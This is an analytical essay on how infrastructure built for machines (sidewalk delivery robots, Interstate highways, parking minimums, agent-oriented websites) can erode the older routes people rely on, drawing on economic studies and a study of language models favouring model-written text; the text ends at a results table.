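Cars took about two decades to gain a secure legal and moral claim to the street, but delivery robots gained a similar claim to the sidewalk before most people had seen one. A 2020 Pennsylvania law classifies the robots as pedestrians and allows those weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel on sidewalks at up to 12 miles per hour, about four times walking speed. Several other states give them similar rights and usually require them to yield to people.

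A robot that stops to give way can still block a narrow sidewalk, whereas a car that stops short of a crosswalk leaves the way clear. In Pittsburgh in October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a wide avenue when she found a delivery robot standing on the ramp she needed to get off the road. She later wrote that the lights were about to change and she had to force her chair up over the curb. The University of Pittsburgh briefly suspended the robots, then let them return. Pennsylvania passed its law the following year.

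Ackerman's experience matches what other disabled people expect. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) reports interviews with 15 people with mobility disabilities. All worried that sidewalk space would be scarce if robots did not move aside, and one feared being trapped. Participants also expected to compete with robots for curb cuts, the sloped gaps in the curb that wheelchair users need. Nine doubted that a robot could steer around someone whose mobility aid moves differently from a person on foot. When shown a picture of several robots on one sidewalk, 14 reacted negatively. The sample is small, and a picture is weaker evidence than an encounter, but the Chicago complaints are about the same problems.

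Chicago is testing delivery robots under a temporary permit to learn whether they can replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing people on the sidewalk. The city licensed Coco Robotics in November 2024, and Serve Robotics started there in September 2025. More than 800 residents have signed a petition to pause the trial, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Their most common complaint is that robots block the way, for example by stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Some respondents reported collisions. Anthony Jonas stumbled over a robot near his home, hit his eyelid on its flag and needed stitches.

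Josh Robertson, who started the petition, liked the robots until one came towards his family with its headlights on and they all instinctively stepped aside. The companies told CBS News that their robots travel at no more than five miles per hour and slow down near people. But requiring robots to yield does little if people step aside first, as the Robertsons did.

On 31 August 2026, several Coco delivery robots leaving their station changed routes at once and filled a Chicago sidewalk. The company apologised and called it a deployment error, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

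Coco and Serve must report injuries to the city. The petition asks the city to publish its safety and accessibility findings and hold a public hearing on them. This request is modest, and the history of cars supports it. In 1924 carmakers collected the accident reports themselves, which helped them decide who was at fault.

Chicago's trial cannot continue past May 2027 unless the city council acts. The robot companies therefore need a vote to stay, whereas in Cincinnati the people who wanted limits on cars had to collect signatures and win a vote. The companies are still expanding. In December 2026 Serve began delivering in three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Each new neighbourhood adds customers and restaurants that would lose something if the permit lapsed.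 Toronto was stricter and banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021.

Delivery robot companies are much weaker than motordom was. Serve Robotics (2026) had deployed more than 2,000 robots across the United States by August, but an average of only 792 were making deliveries each day, including robots inside hospitals. In the second quarter the company took in $3.2 million and lost $64 million. Advertising brought in nearly half of its food delivery revenue. Serve also cut its forecast for the year because Uber Eats sent fewer orders than expected. Hardly anyone owns a delivery robot, whereas many voters in Cincinnati owned cars or hoped to, and a resident who loses the service can still order dinner. Serve does have $240 million in cash and securities, so it can keep operating at a loss for a while.

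### Scoring streets for robots

Franchi, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *The Robotability Score*, propose a measure of how well a street suits wheeled robots. They interviewed ten experts and settled on 24 features, including sidewalk width, curb ramps, pedestrian numbers and GPS signal strength. Then 47 people, mostly roboticists, compared randomly chosen pairs of features and picked the one in each pair that mattered more for robot navigation. For each pair, the researchers divided the votes for one feature by the votes for the other and put the ratios in a table. They then calculated feature weights that fit the whole table and add up to 1 (the table's principal eigenvector, rescaled).

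The score R for a point on a sidewalk is

R = Σ pᵢ × wᵢ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the amount of feature i at that point, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The sign pᵢ is +1 if the feature helps a robot and −1 if it hinders one. The three crowd features all hinder robots, and together they make up about 28 percent of the total weight. They are pedestrian density (0.111), crowd dynamics, meaning why people are moving about (0.084), and pedestrian flow (0.081). Good surfaces, wide sidewalks and curb ramps have a combined weight of 0.176. An empty street with the worst surface, the narrowest sidewalk and no ramps would therefore outscore a packed street with the best of all three, if the two were otherwise equal.

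Franchi and colleagues calculated the score at 1.9 million points in New York, using 19 of the features for which they had data. They estimated crowding from 7.6 million dashcam images taken in August 2023. The best area scored three times as high as the worst. To test the result, they took a motorised trash barrel to two places with high scores and two with low ones during the afternoon rush. It moved easily on quiet blocks in Elmhurst and Sutton Place. In Herald Square, amused pedestrians surrounded it and its drivers lost sight of it several times. In Jackson Heights, crowds and food stands kept getting in its way.

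The test is only weak evidence for the score. Two researchers steered the barrel with a joystick, so the test measured how hard the streets were for them to navigate, not for a robot's software. It also covered only four sites, and the difficulty of Herald Square at rush hour was predictable. The weights depend heavily on who answered the survey, as Franchi and colleagues acknowledge. Among the seven or so respondents from outside robotics, including the accessibility experts and urban planners, sidewalk width ranked first and pedestrian density was about level with slope and surface roughness.

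Franchi and colleagues write that the score should not lead cities to put robots before people, and describe it as a way for roboticists to judge where a robot can work. Used that way, it would steer robots away from crowds, which is good for pedestrians. The score could harm pedestrians if others adopt it as a target, because it falls when a sidewalk has more people or denser street furniture. An operator can get a higher score by moving its robots to a quieter street, but a business district that wants deliveries could raise its own score by removing benches and discouraging people from lingering.

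Traffic engineers have made a similar mistake before. For decades they graded American roads by how long drivers were delayed, so a crosswalk that let more people cross could lower a street's grade. A city can avoid repeating the mistake by using the robot score in reverse, to map the streets where its permits should not allow robots.

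## Separate routes for machines and the decline of the older route

The new traffic rules kept most walkers out of the roadway, but a car in a city still had to stop at junctions, signals and crosswalks. Drivers could keep up a high speed only on a road without any of these. From the 1950s the United States built such roads on a huge scale. They are limited-access highways, which vehicles enter by ramps and which pedestrians may not use at all. In 139 large metropolitan areas, the length of Interstate highway grew from 161 miles in 1950 to 16,716 in 1990, according to Baum-Snow (2007), in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*

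No law abolished the older ways of getting about. Buses and sidewalks became less useful as passengers, money and homes moved elsewhere.

### How the Interstates were paid for

Congress asked for a national highway plan in 1944, and by 1947 the federal roads commissioner had approved 37,324 miles of routes, but there was little federal money to build them. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 expanded the system to 41,000 miles and authorised $25 billion for 1957 to 1969 to cover the federal share, which was 90 percent of construction costs, according to the Federal Highway Administration. The states paid the other 10 percent and chose the detailed routes.

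The federal share came from a new Highway Trust Fund, which used fuel and vehicle taxes to pay for the roads, as Linda Hall Library's *Ribbons Across the Land* explains. Before 1956, highway money had come from the Treasury's general fund, with no formal link to fuel taxes, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Highway Policy Under President Eisenhower, 1955-1956*. After the change, more driving brought in more fuel tax to pay for more highways, while bus and pedestrian travel had no fund that grew with use.

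With the federal government paying 90 percent, a $10 million highway cost a state $1 million, while a city that wanted to spend $10 million on buses or tracks had to find most of it locally. Even a state official who thought buses and highways equally useful would have had good reason to choose the highway. According to *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011), federal support for public transport came to less than $5 billion in the decade from 1960, in 2003 prices. The $25 billion for Interstates was worth roughly $150 billion in the same prices.

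### Homes in the path

*Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) describes early design standards that called for several highways to meet near each city's business district, with one or more ring roads around the outside. The federal government published suggested urban routes in 1955, but state highway departments made the final choice. Officials often used the highways to clear neighbourhoods they considered blighted, many of which were Black. In Miami, they ran Interstate 95 through Overtown, the centre of the city's Black business and cultural life, and rejected a route along an abandoned railway that would have displaced fewer people. *Displacement and Infrastructure Provision* (Valenzuela-Casasempere, 2026) found this pattern across the country. People living within two kilometres of the new highways were poorer, less educated and more likely to be Black than people farther away.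 The paper found no such difference along federally proposed routes that were never built.

The highway programme displaced more than a million people in over 475,000 households between 1957 and 1977, according to US Department of Transportation figures reported by NBC News. Valenzuela-Casasempere matched addresses in the 1950 census to the land that the highways later took, and estimated that construction destroyed the homes of about 456,000 people between 1956 and 1970, less than half of an older estimate for the same years. His count may be low, since it covers only metropolitan areas and excludes homes built after 1950.

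He also linked the census to death records from 1988 to 2007. People whose homes the builders had destroyed died about a month earlier, on average, than neighbours who had lived 100 to 200 metres from the highway. The effect disappeared where states had helped with moving costs, although the payments were at most $200.

### Central cities lose residents

It is hard to tell how far highways caused people to leave city centres, because states may have built more highways in places that people were already leaving. Baum-Snow used the 1947 highway plan to avoid this problem. The plan was meant to connect distant cities and serve national defence, so the number of highways it gave a city had little to do with local commuting. He counted "rays", roads that run from the business district to the area outside the central city, with a highway through the centre counting as two. Each additional ray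 in the plan led to about half an additional ray being built. He used the variation in rays that came from the plan to estimate how the roads affected population between 1950 and 1990.

Each ray reduced the population of the central city by roughly 9 percent, so a highway through the centre, which forms two rays, reduced it by about 18 percent. The total population of the central cities, within their 1950 boundaries, fell by 17 percent over the period, while their metropolitan areas grew by 72 percent. Baum-Snow estimates that without the Interstates the central cities would have grown by about 8 percent.

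In *Highway Penetration of Central Cities* (2008), Cox, Gordon and Redfearn dispute this and consider the 18 percent figure implausibly large. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How much did highways really matter for suburbanization?* (2009), they attribute the growth of suburbs mainly to rising wealth, consumer preferences and better transport and communications. They also point out that suburbs were outgrowing central cities well before 1950. Early suburbs grew along streetcar lines.

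Baum-Snow accepts that the early start shows highways were not the only cause. He told Brown University (2006) that cities would probably have spread out anyway, though much less, and he estimates that highways explain about a third of the change in central cities relative to their metropolitan areas. The early start does not undermine his comparison between cities with many planned highways and cities with few. He also found that the planned highways did not predict changes in central-city population between 1910 and 1950, before they were built. The exact size of the effect is less certain, with his main estimates ranging from about 10 to 12 percent per ray and those that do not rely on the plan nearer 6.

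Jobs moved out much less than residents did. *Urban Transport Expansions, Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies* (Baum-Snow, 2011) estimated that each radial highway displaced 16 percent of the central city's working residents but only about 4 to 6 percent of its jobs. Many people therefore still had to commute to the centre, but from farther away and often from places with too few people to support a bus.

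### Harm near the highway and benefits farther out

Shorter commutes can explain why suburbs grew faster than city centres, but they do not easily explain why so many centres shrank. Brinkman and Lin think freeways contributed by making nearby neighbourhoods worse places to live. In 64 metropolitan areas from 1950 to 2010, they found that neighbourhoods near the centre declined more if they were next to a freeway. Residents there already lived close to their jobs, so they gained little from the freeway to offset its noise, pollution and the loss of connections. In the suburbs, better access offset more of the harm, and sometimes all of it.

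Brinkman and Lin also built a model of Chicago in which people choose where to live and work, and fitted it to 2000 data. Being next to a freeway made a neighbourhood 18 percent less attractive to live in, and most of this effect had faded 2.4 miles away. Removing the harm in the model while keeping the faster commutes raised the city's population by about 8 percent, a third of the decline that Baum-Snow attributes to highways. The harm was equivalent to about 5 percent of income. These last figures depend on the model and on one city, so they are rougher than the neighbourhood comparison.

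About half the harm came from the freeway acting as a barrier. Brinkman and Lin used travel diaries from 1953 to 1994 to study trips of up to three miles that a new freeway had interrupted. People made fewer of these trips, and the trips took longer. This is the most direct evidence that the machine route damaged the human one, because most trips that people could make on foot are this short. The sidewalks on each side of the freeway were still open, but they connected fewer places.

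The highways also brought large benefits. Drivers got long stretches of road without junctions and saved travel time, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Barriers, Blockages, and Blacktop* notes. Valenzuela-Casasempere, who studied the people who lost their homes, accepts that trade and economic growth increased. A faster commute also brings more land within reach of the city, which lowers rents and lets families afford more space. These advantages attracted people. Duranton and Turner found that a 10 percent larger road network increased a metropolitan area's population by 2 percent over 20 years. Brinkman and Lin think that the programme probably benefited the country as a whole, and that planners could have increased the gain by keeping freeways farther from downtown or covering them.

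### New lanes fill with traffic

Drivers' time savings did not last on busy highways. Duranton and Turner used data from 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 to compare the length of Interstate lanes with the total distance that vehicles travelled on them. Cities with heavy traffic might build more lanes, so Duranton and Turner also needed variation in lanes that was unrelated to current demand. They used the 1947 highway plan, railway lines from 1898 and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Modern highways often follow these old routes, but the explorers could hardly have foreseen traffic 150 years later.

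In their preferred estimate, 10 percent more Interstate lanes led to 10.3 percent more driving on Interstates, so traffic per lane and congestion stayed about the same.

Trucks accounted for 19 to 29 percent of the extra driving, and people who moved to the area for 5 to 21 percent. Existing residents also drove more. Little of the extra traffic came from other roads, so most of it was new. Much of this driving was worth something to the people who did it, or they would not have made the trips. A wider highway can therefore be useful even if traffic never moves faster, but it will not end congestion.

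Duranton and Turner also found that adding buses had no measurable effect on the amount of traffic. If a bus takes some drivers off a busy highway, other drivers use the space. This weakens the case for buses as a cure for congestion, but not as transport for people who can't drive.

### How a bus service declines

Americans took about 23 billion trips on public transport in 1946 and fewer than 7 billion in 1972, by the industry's count. The 1946 figure was unusually high because wartime shortages of fuel and tyres had just ended. Interstates cannot explain most of the fall, because ridership was already below 10 billion in 1960, when states had opened only 22 percent of the urban Interstate mileage that existed in 1990. Car ownership and suburban growth had begun to draw passengers away from buses earlier, and the highways made it harder to win them back.

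A bus becomes less useful to its remaining passengers when others leave. In 1972 the economist Herbert Mohring described this effect from the other direction, as a benefit of adding passengers. Suppose Q passengers an hour arrive at random along a route with f buses an hour. The average wait is half the gap between buses, or 1/(2f) hours. If each bus run costs c and an hour of a passenger's waiting is worth w, the total cost per hour is

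c × f + w × Q / (2f)

More buses raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest when

f = √(w × Q / 2c)

The best frequency is therefore proportional to the square root of the number of passengers. If a bus run costs $100 and passengers' waiting time is valued at $20 an hour, a route with 360 passengers an hour should have six buses an hour, with an average wait of five minutes. If three quarters of the passengers buy cars, the remaining 90 should have three buses an hour, with an average wait of ten minutes. The bus cost per passenger also doubles, from $1.67 to $3.33. In this example, buses become half as frequent even though the operator is doing its best for passengers.

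Longer waits drive away more passengers. In many studies, a 10 percent cut in frequency reduces ridership by about 5 percent. If the operator follows the square-root rule, the decline soon levels off. An initial loss of 10 percent of passengers leads to about 5 percent fewer buses, which loses another 2.5 percent of passengers, and so on, for a total loss of about 13 percent. A company that depends on fares is likely to cut buses in proportion to riders instead, and the total loss then reaches about 20 percent. Most American public transport depended on fares until governments began to subsidise it heavily in the 1970s. A subsidy cannot undo the original loss, but it can keep service from being cut as much as ridership falls.

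A wider road can even leave drivers worse off, an effect called the Downs–Thomson paradox after Anthony Downs and J. M. Thomson. Suppose 10,000 people commute either by car or by a train on its own track, and choose whichever is faster. At first 6,000 drive and 4,000 take the train, and both trips take 40 minutes, including a ten-minute wait for the train. The city then widens the road to carry about a third more cars. The drive drops to 26 minutes, and train passengers begin to switch. As they leave, the railway runs fewer trains. People stop switching when 9,000 drive and 1,000 take the train. The wait is then 20 minutes, and both trips take 50 minutes, ten more than before the road was widened.

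These numbers come from a standard congestion formula and were chosen to show the effect. The paradox occurs only when commuters can easily switch, the railway cuts its service as they leave, and the number of travellers is fixed. Duranton and Turner's results show that the number of trips is not fixed, so the paradox is better read as a warning than as a description of most cities.

### Bank branches

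Banks went through a similar change before AI agents existed. According to the consumer group Which?, British banks and building societies have closed more than 6,000 branches since the beginning of 2015, out of roughly 10,000. Customers could still use the counter, but they had moved to websites and phones, and a branch costs about as much to run for 50 visitors a day as for 200. Unlike a bus route, which can run half as often, a branch can shorten its hours only so far before the bank closes it.

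The economist Hoai-Luu Nguyen studied American bank branches that closed after mergers to measure how closures affect the people nearby. When two banks with branches in the same neighbourhood merge, they often close one of the branches for reasons unrelated to the local economy. After a closure, new lending to small businesses in the neighbourhood fell by $453,000 a year, from $4.7 million, and stayed lower for up to six years. The effect faded within six miles. These neighbourhoods usually had other banks, so borrowers had not lost all access to credit. Nguyen argues that lending fell because branch staff know things about local firms that another bank cannot quickly learn.

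Her study shows that a nearby substitute may not replace a human route even when it offers the same product. It does not show that online banking caused the closures, since she deliberately chose closures with a different cause.

### Software without a screen

Software companies have begun to sell headless software, which an AI agent can use without a screen. Lee describes it as giving agents direct access to data and functions, and names the business software firms HubSpot and Box among its advocates. In April 2026 Salesforce, which sells software for tracking customers, announced Headless 360. It opens the company's platform to agents through APIs, MCP tools and typed commands, so they need no browser. Salespeople can still log in and use the screens as before. Lee expects programs built around their screens to lose some of their power to set prices, because agents will use them as stores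 of data.

Writers who propose designing for agents disagree about the future of screens. The web designers Greenwood and Andersen (2026), in *Are we still designing for humans?*, want sites to have a richer layer for people and a plain store of information for machines. They compare this to shopping streets, where dull shops lost out to online retailers while places that people enjoy visiting survived. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, expect screens to become secondary, used mainly for supervision, debugging and exceptions. They do not expect graphical interfaces to disappear, and they list designing for both people and agents as an unsolved problem. *The Interface Is No Longer the Product*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, predicts that documents and dashboards will become views of an underlying structure that agents edit directly, so that people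 would still see slides, for example, but no longer work on them.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest. It proposes a new text format for agents, which sites would at first publish beside their ordinary pages. Eventually the agent format would become the main one, and sites would keep HTML for "legacy browser compatibility". The paper compares this to the move from HTTP to its encrypted version, HTTPS, when sites supported both for years before HTTPS took over. But a visitor to an HTTPS page sees the same page as before, so nobody needed the old route once browsers had changed. People can't switch to reading a format made for machines, so they would depend either on the HTML that sites still maintained or on an agent.

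These are all arguments and forecasts, not measurements of what happens to people. In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) expect agents to do the navigating, and call them "mid users" and people "end users". They also expect some information and services to exist mainly for agents. On such a web, fewer people would see a page directly, but people would still depend on its contents.

### Upkeep of a page that fewer people use

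For a web page, the closest counterpart to the Mohring effect is maintenance, since the page itself does not run less often when it has fewer visitors. Suppose that a shop's order form breaks from time to time, and that the shop finds the fault only when it next tests the form. Each test costs money, and each day that a fault goes undiscovered loses sales in proportion to the number of people who use the form. As with buses, the best number of tests is proportional to the square root of the number of users. If three quarters of the users switch to agents that order through a separate interface, a shop that tested weekly should test every two weeks, and the average fault would then last seven days instead of three and a half.

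This is an inference from the formula, and two things could offset it. The first is cheap AI testing. If the cost of a test fell to a quarter, the shop should go back to testing weekly. The second is agents using the ordinary form. The shop loses their orders too when the form breaks, so they give it the same reason to maintain the form as human customers do. A separate interface is cheaper for agents, but it removes that reason. People who want the human route to last should therefore welcome agents that use it, at least until there are enough of them to slow it down.

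Websites that depend on advertising face a greater problem, because agents do not look at advertisements. Most of the evidence so far comes from search engines that answer questions at the top of the page, which keeps people from visiting the sites that supplied the answers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 percent when it did not. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits. Google mostly shows summaries for questions that a short answer can settle, and people would have clicked less on those anyway, so the summaries probably caused only part of the difference.

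After correcting its figures for bots that posed as people, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8 percent from a year earlier. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it finds its volunteer editors and donors among its readers, and the foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer of both. The fall is much smaller than the three-quarters drop in the bus example.

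Other figures show steeper falls. Bandara and colleagues report that the share of people who click the top search result fell from 27 to 11 percent as AI answers spread, and that the homework service Chegg lost 49 percent of its traffic. The click figure comes from a company that sells search tools, and Chegg is not a typical site because its customers can get homework answers directly from a chatbot. Bandara and colleagues also cite data that Cloudflare published in mid-2025 on crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. Google's crawler copied about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back, while OpenAI's copied 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. These ratios exaggerate the gap somewhat, because visits that start in a phone app often arrive with no record of their source. On a small scale, Greenwood and Andersen have also seen AI bots sharply increase traffic on some clients' sites while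 some organisations lost human visitors.

Together these figures show that fewer people are visiting some websites. They provide little evidence about agents that run errands, which are newer, and none about whether the remaining pages have become worse. Nobody appears to have measured whether people now take longer to book a ticket or fill in a form because a company moved its effort to agents. A researcher could test this by giving people the same tasks on the same sites every year and comparing sites that had added agent interfaces with similar ones that had not.

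For now, the older route often works better than the one built for machines. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, agents did far worse with ServiceNow's ready-made MCP server than through its ordinary screens. ServiceNow's customers would notice at once if it neglected those screens. An early sign of decline would be a function that a company offers to agents but never adds to the screens people use.

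### Buildings laid out for machines

Buildings are harder to adapt than websites because a wall or a floor can't take one form for people and another for machines. The Walmart near Dallas that is cutting holes in its wall for delivery drones first had them pick up parcels from free-standing posts outside. The openings save workers the trip to the posts. Customers still use the front door, and the store has lost only some wall space. If drone orders grew until most goods left through the wall, the aisles and checkouts would serve fewer people, and the store would have reason to cut them back, as a bank does with a little-used branch. There is no evidence that this has happened there.

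Lee's other example is CloudKitchens, run by Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber. It rents kitchens to restaurants that cook only for delivery. Suppliers unload on one side of the building, and drivers collect the meals on the other. The company is now refitting some of these kitchens for robots. Kalanick argues that a robot built to make 1,000 pancakes an hour will do it better than one shaped like a cook.

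Delivery kitchens had no tables for diners even before robots were introduced. Customers order by app and a courier brings the food, so replacing the cooks with machines does not further reduce customers' access. The cooks, however, could lose access to the building. A kitchen with narrow gaps and no room to stand would be hard to return to human use if the robots failed or the company closed.

Lee also forecasts that apartment buildings will have landing spots for drones and that robots with specialised shapes will probably outnumber humanoid ones. He hopes that if machines take over factories, kitchens and warehouses, people will have the money and freedom to build places purely for themselves, but adds that "the danger is that human spaces become incidental". Adding a landing spot to a roof would take little from residents, but replacing the lobby where they collect their parcels would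 take more, particularly from anyone whose deliveries still came by hand.

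## When every building or website must serve the machine

No law requires an apartment building to have a landing spot for drones, and Walmart chose to cut the openings in its wall. American towns gave owners less choice about cars. From the 1920s, they kept shops away from houses and required owners to provide parking, whether or not their tenants and customers drove. In many places, a shopkeeper could not legally open a shop only for customers on foot.

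### Separate districts

Zoning divides a town into districts and limits what owners may build in each. Euclid, a suburb of Cleveland, adopted an ordinance in 1922 that kept apartment buildings, shops and factories out of districts reserved for houses. Ambler Realty, which hoped to sell 68 acres there for industry, sued. In Euclid v. Ambler (1926) the US Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. Justice George Sutherland wrote that an apartment building among houses was often "a mere parasite". He also complained that such buildings filled the streets with moving and parked cars and left children less room to play.

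After the ruling removed the main legal doubt about zoning, towns across the country adopted zoning codes. Euclid banned shops from its housing districts but allowed houses in its shop districts. Many later codes also banned houses from commercial districts, which left each district with a single use. Someone who lives in the middle of a mile-square housing district must walk at least half a mile, about ten minutes, to reach a place where a shop is allowed. Driving there takes a minute or two.

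### Four parking spaces per 1,000 square feet

Columbus, Ohio, introduced the first American parking requirement in 1923, three years before the Euclid ruling. It required off-street parking at apartment houses, as Donald Shoup notes in *The Practice of Parking Requirements* (2006). Fresno, California, extended such requirements to hotels and hospitals in 1939, and thousands of cities now set parking minimums for hundreds of kinds of building.

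Planners usually require enough spaces to meet the peak demand for free parking, according to *The trouble with minimum parking requirements* (Shoup, 1999). As a result, Americans park free on 99 percent of car trips. Free parking encourages driving, which raises the peak demand that planners use to set the next requirement, as *The high cost of free parking* (Shoup, 1997) describes.

For offices, the median requirement in a survey of 117 cities was four spaces per 1,000 square feet of floor, as Shoup (2014) reports in *The High Cost of Minimum Parking Requirements*. The City of Columbia, Illinois' *Chapter 17.58 Office Park 1 Zoning Code* (2001) has the same rule, worded as one space for every 250 square feet. A parking space takes up about 330 square feet, including its share of the aisle that cars use to reach it. So the requirement comes to

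4 spaces × 330 square feet = 1,320 square feet of parking

for every 1,000 square feet of offices. The cars get more room than the people who work there.

Building upward does not solve the problem if the cars park on the ground. On a lot of area A, a building with n storeys can have at most this much floor space:

F = A / (1/n + 1.32)

A one-storey building can have floor space equal to 43 percent of the site's area, and a four-storey building 64 percent. The figure never passes 76 percent, however tall the building, because each added floor needs more parking.

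On an older street, four-storey buildings that cover 80 percent of their lots have floor space equal to 320 percent of the lot area, five times as much as four-storey buildings with the required parking. Someone on a ten-minute walk there passes five times as many workplaces. The newer district, with its required parking, needs five times the land to fit the same offices, which makes it about 2.2 times as wide. A bus stop in it serves about a fifth as many workers, so by the square-root rule for bus frequency, the route should run fewer than half as many buses. More people then drive, which adds to the number of cars planners count.

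Parking garages save land but are expensive. *No Such Thing as Free Parking* (Schwartz, 2026) puts the average cost across 17 American cities at $52,000 per space above ground and $73,000 below, excluding land. In Las Vegas, 1,000 square feet of office space costs $232,500 to build, or $400,500 with the required parking underground. Shoup argued that this cost pushes developers towards cheap land at the edge of town, where they can use surface lots.

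After Oakland began requiring a parking space for each new apartment, the cost of building an apartment rose 18 percent and the number of homes per acre fell 30 percent, according to Access Magazine's *The High Cost of Free Parking*. Developers built fewer, larger apartments because a larger apartment did not require a second space. Other things in Oakland may have changed too, but the drop is large and the incentive is clear. Tenants without cars still paid for the space through their rent.

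### Jobs within reach without a car

Transport researchers often measure access by counting the jobs that a typical worker can reach within 30 minutes, the definition in the University of Minnesota's *Returning congestion and transit reductions lead to lower job accessibility nationwide* (2024). In 2019 workers could reach 55.8 times as many jobs by car as by public transport, on average across 50 large metropolitan areas. That figure comes from *Job Access and Commuting by Auto & Transit* on New Geography, a website that generally favours suburbs and cars, but it draws on the university's data. The Metropolitan Council, which plans transport for the Minneapolis–St Paul area, reports 741,265 jobs reachable by car and 14,171 by public transport.

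Part of this gap comes from speed rather than from zoning and parking rules. In half an hour a walker covers 1.5 miles and a driver averaging 25 miles per hour covers 12.5. The driver can therefore reach an area about 69 times as large, which would contain about 69 times as many jobs at any density if jobs were spread evenly. A bus passenger who spends ten minutes walking and ten waiting does not get much farther than the walker. Lower density reduces the absolute number of jobs within reach, which the ratio does not show. If density falls by half, a driver who could reach 700,000 jobs can still reach 350,000 and will hardly notice, but someone who could reach 14,000 has 7,000 left, and few of those may suit them.

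A bus stop near a workplace doesn't mean most workers can get there by public transport. Brookings' *Where the Jobs Are*, an older study of the 100 largest metropolitan areas, found that over three quarters of jobs were in neighbourhoods with public transport. Yet only about 27 percent of an area's workforce could reach the typical job by public transport within 90 minutes. Brookings blamed the spread of jobs into the suburbs.

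The 2024 edition of the University of Minnesota's *Access Across America* reports that access to jobs by public transport rose in nearly 86 percent of the 50 largest areas, after falling during the pandemic. But the typical commuter can still reach only 1.2 percent of a region's jobs by public transport in half an hour, according to New Geography's *Auto/Transit Job Access Ratios*.

### Rules or buyers

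Randal O'Toole, a transport analyst then at the libertarian Cato Institute, thought businesses would have provided the parking without the rules, because those that lack it lose customers to competitors that have it. Shoup replied in Streetsblog's *The Market for Parking Is Anything But Free* (2010) that, if so, dropping the requirements would change nothing. A developer who wanted more parking could still build it.

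The best numbers, which Shoup cites, come from the economists Cutter and Franco. Across 9,279 properties in Los Angeles County, the rules required an average of 3.02 parking spaces per 1,000 square feet of offices, and developers built 3.03. If demand had set the supply, many developers would have built well over the minimum. The match could also mean that planners had copied what developers were already building. But at restaurants and similar businesses with high requirements, the last space cost $14,700 more than it added to the value of the building, which suggests that owners built it only because the rules required it.

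O'Toole was still partly right. Schwartz accepts that most office developers would provide some parking without a rule, and once most customers drive, a shop at the edge of town needs somewhere for them to park. The evidence about developers is also a poor guide to what households wanted, and many plainly liked having a driveway. The rules seem to have added to existing demand for parking, and they prevented developers from building for people who did not want it. At least 12 of Schwartz's 17 cities have since cut or abolished their parking minimums.

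### Audits for agents

On the web, the pressure to accommodate AI agents comes almost entirely from competition. Website owners have no legal duty to serve agents, but they may lose sales if agents can't use their sites, much as O'Toole expected a shop without parking to lose business.

In June 2026 Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (2026) presented an "Agentic browsing" category of tests in Google's Lighthouse tool. It refers to agents as "non-human users" and checks whether a page's buttons and links have names in the accessibility tree, which screen readers also use. It also checks whether parts of the page move while it loads, which can make an agent click the wrong thing, and whether the page offers tools through WebMCP.

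Most of this helps people too. Blind people need buttons to have names as much as agents do, and pages that don't shift help people avoid tapping advertisements by mistake. Unlike parking, which took land that could have held shops, a button label takes nothing from anyone. Only the WebMCP check concerns something that people do not use themselves.

The audit reports which checks a page passes and gives no overall ranking. Search Engine Journal reported that Google's own page about the audit had problems that might hinder agents. The audit could still become commercially important. Google has used a measure of how much a page's layout shifts as a factor in search ranking since 2021, and if it did the same with WebMCP, many site owners would feel they had to add it. Google has not announced any plan to do so.

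Trade writers are already urging owners to hurry. In *Make Something Agents Want*, Manic (2026) argues that agents must be a real sales channel because six companies in different industries independently made the same bet on them, but companies also make the same bet when they fear being left out.

Some evidence suggests that adapting a site helps AI agents use it. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of one online shop with the same products, prices and checkout. The first kept its product data inside scripts. The second also published the data in a structured format, labelled more of its buttons, and added dates and evidence for its claims. Three models tried each of five tasks ten times on each version. The agents fully completed 89.3 percent of runs on the adapted shop and 49.3 percent on the other. The changes helped most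 with extracting product details and comparing products, and hardly at all with finding the shop's policies.

The second shop had extra information as well as a clearer structure, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The models were also well behind current ones, which probably need less help. Elnaffar and Rashidi tested no human shoppers. Still, if a tenth of a shop's customers sent agents like these, and every failed task meant a lost order, the unadapted shop would lose about four more orders in every hundred than the adapted one.

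### Models that choose text written by models

Agents may also favour some sellers because of how those sellers write. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of texts about the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to recommend. The pairs covered 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both wrote the model texts and made the choices.

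For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human advertisement to a list of features, and the models wrote new advertisements from the list. This kept the facts the same and changed the prose. The choosing model received each pair twice, once in each order. For comparison, 13 research assistants also chose between the texts without knowing which one a model had written. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model-written text.

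| | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

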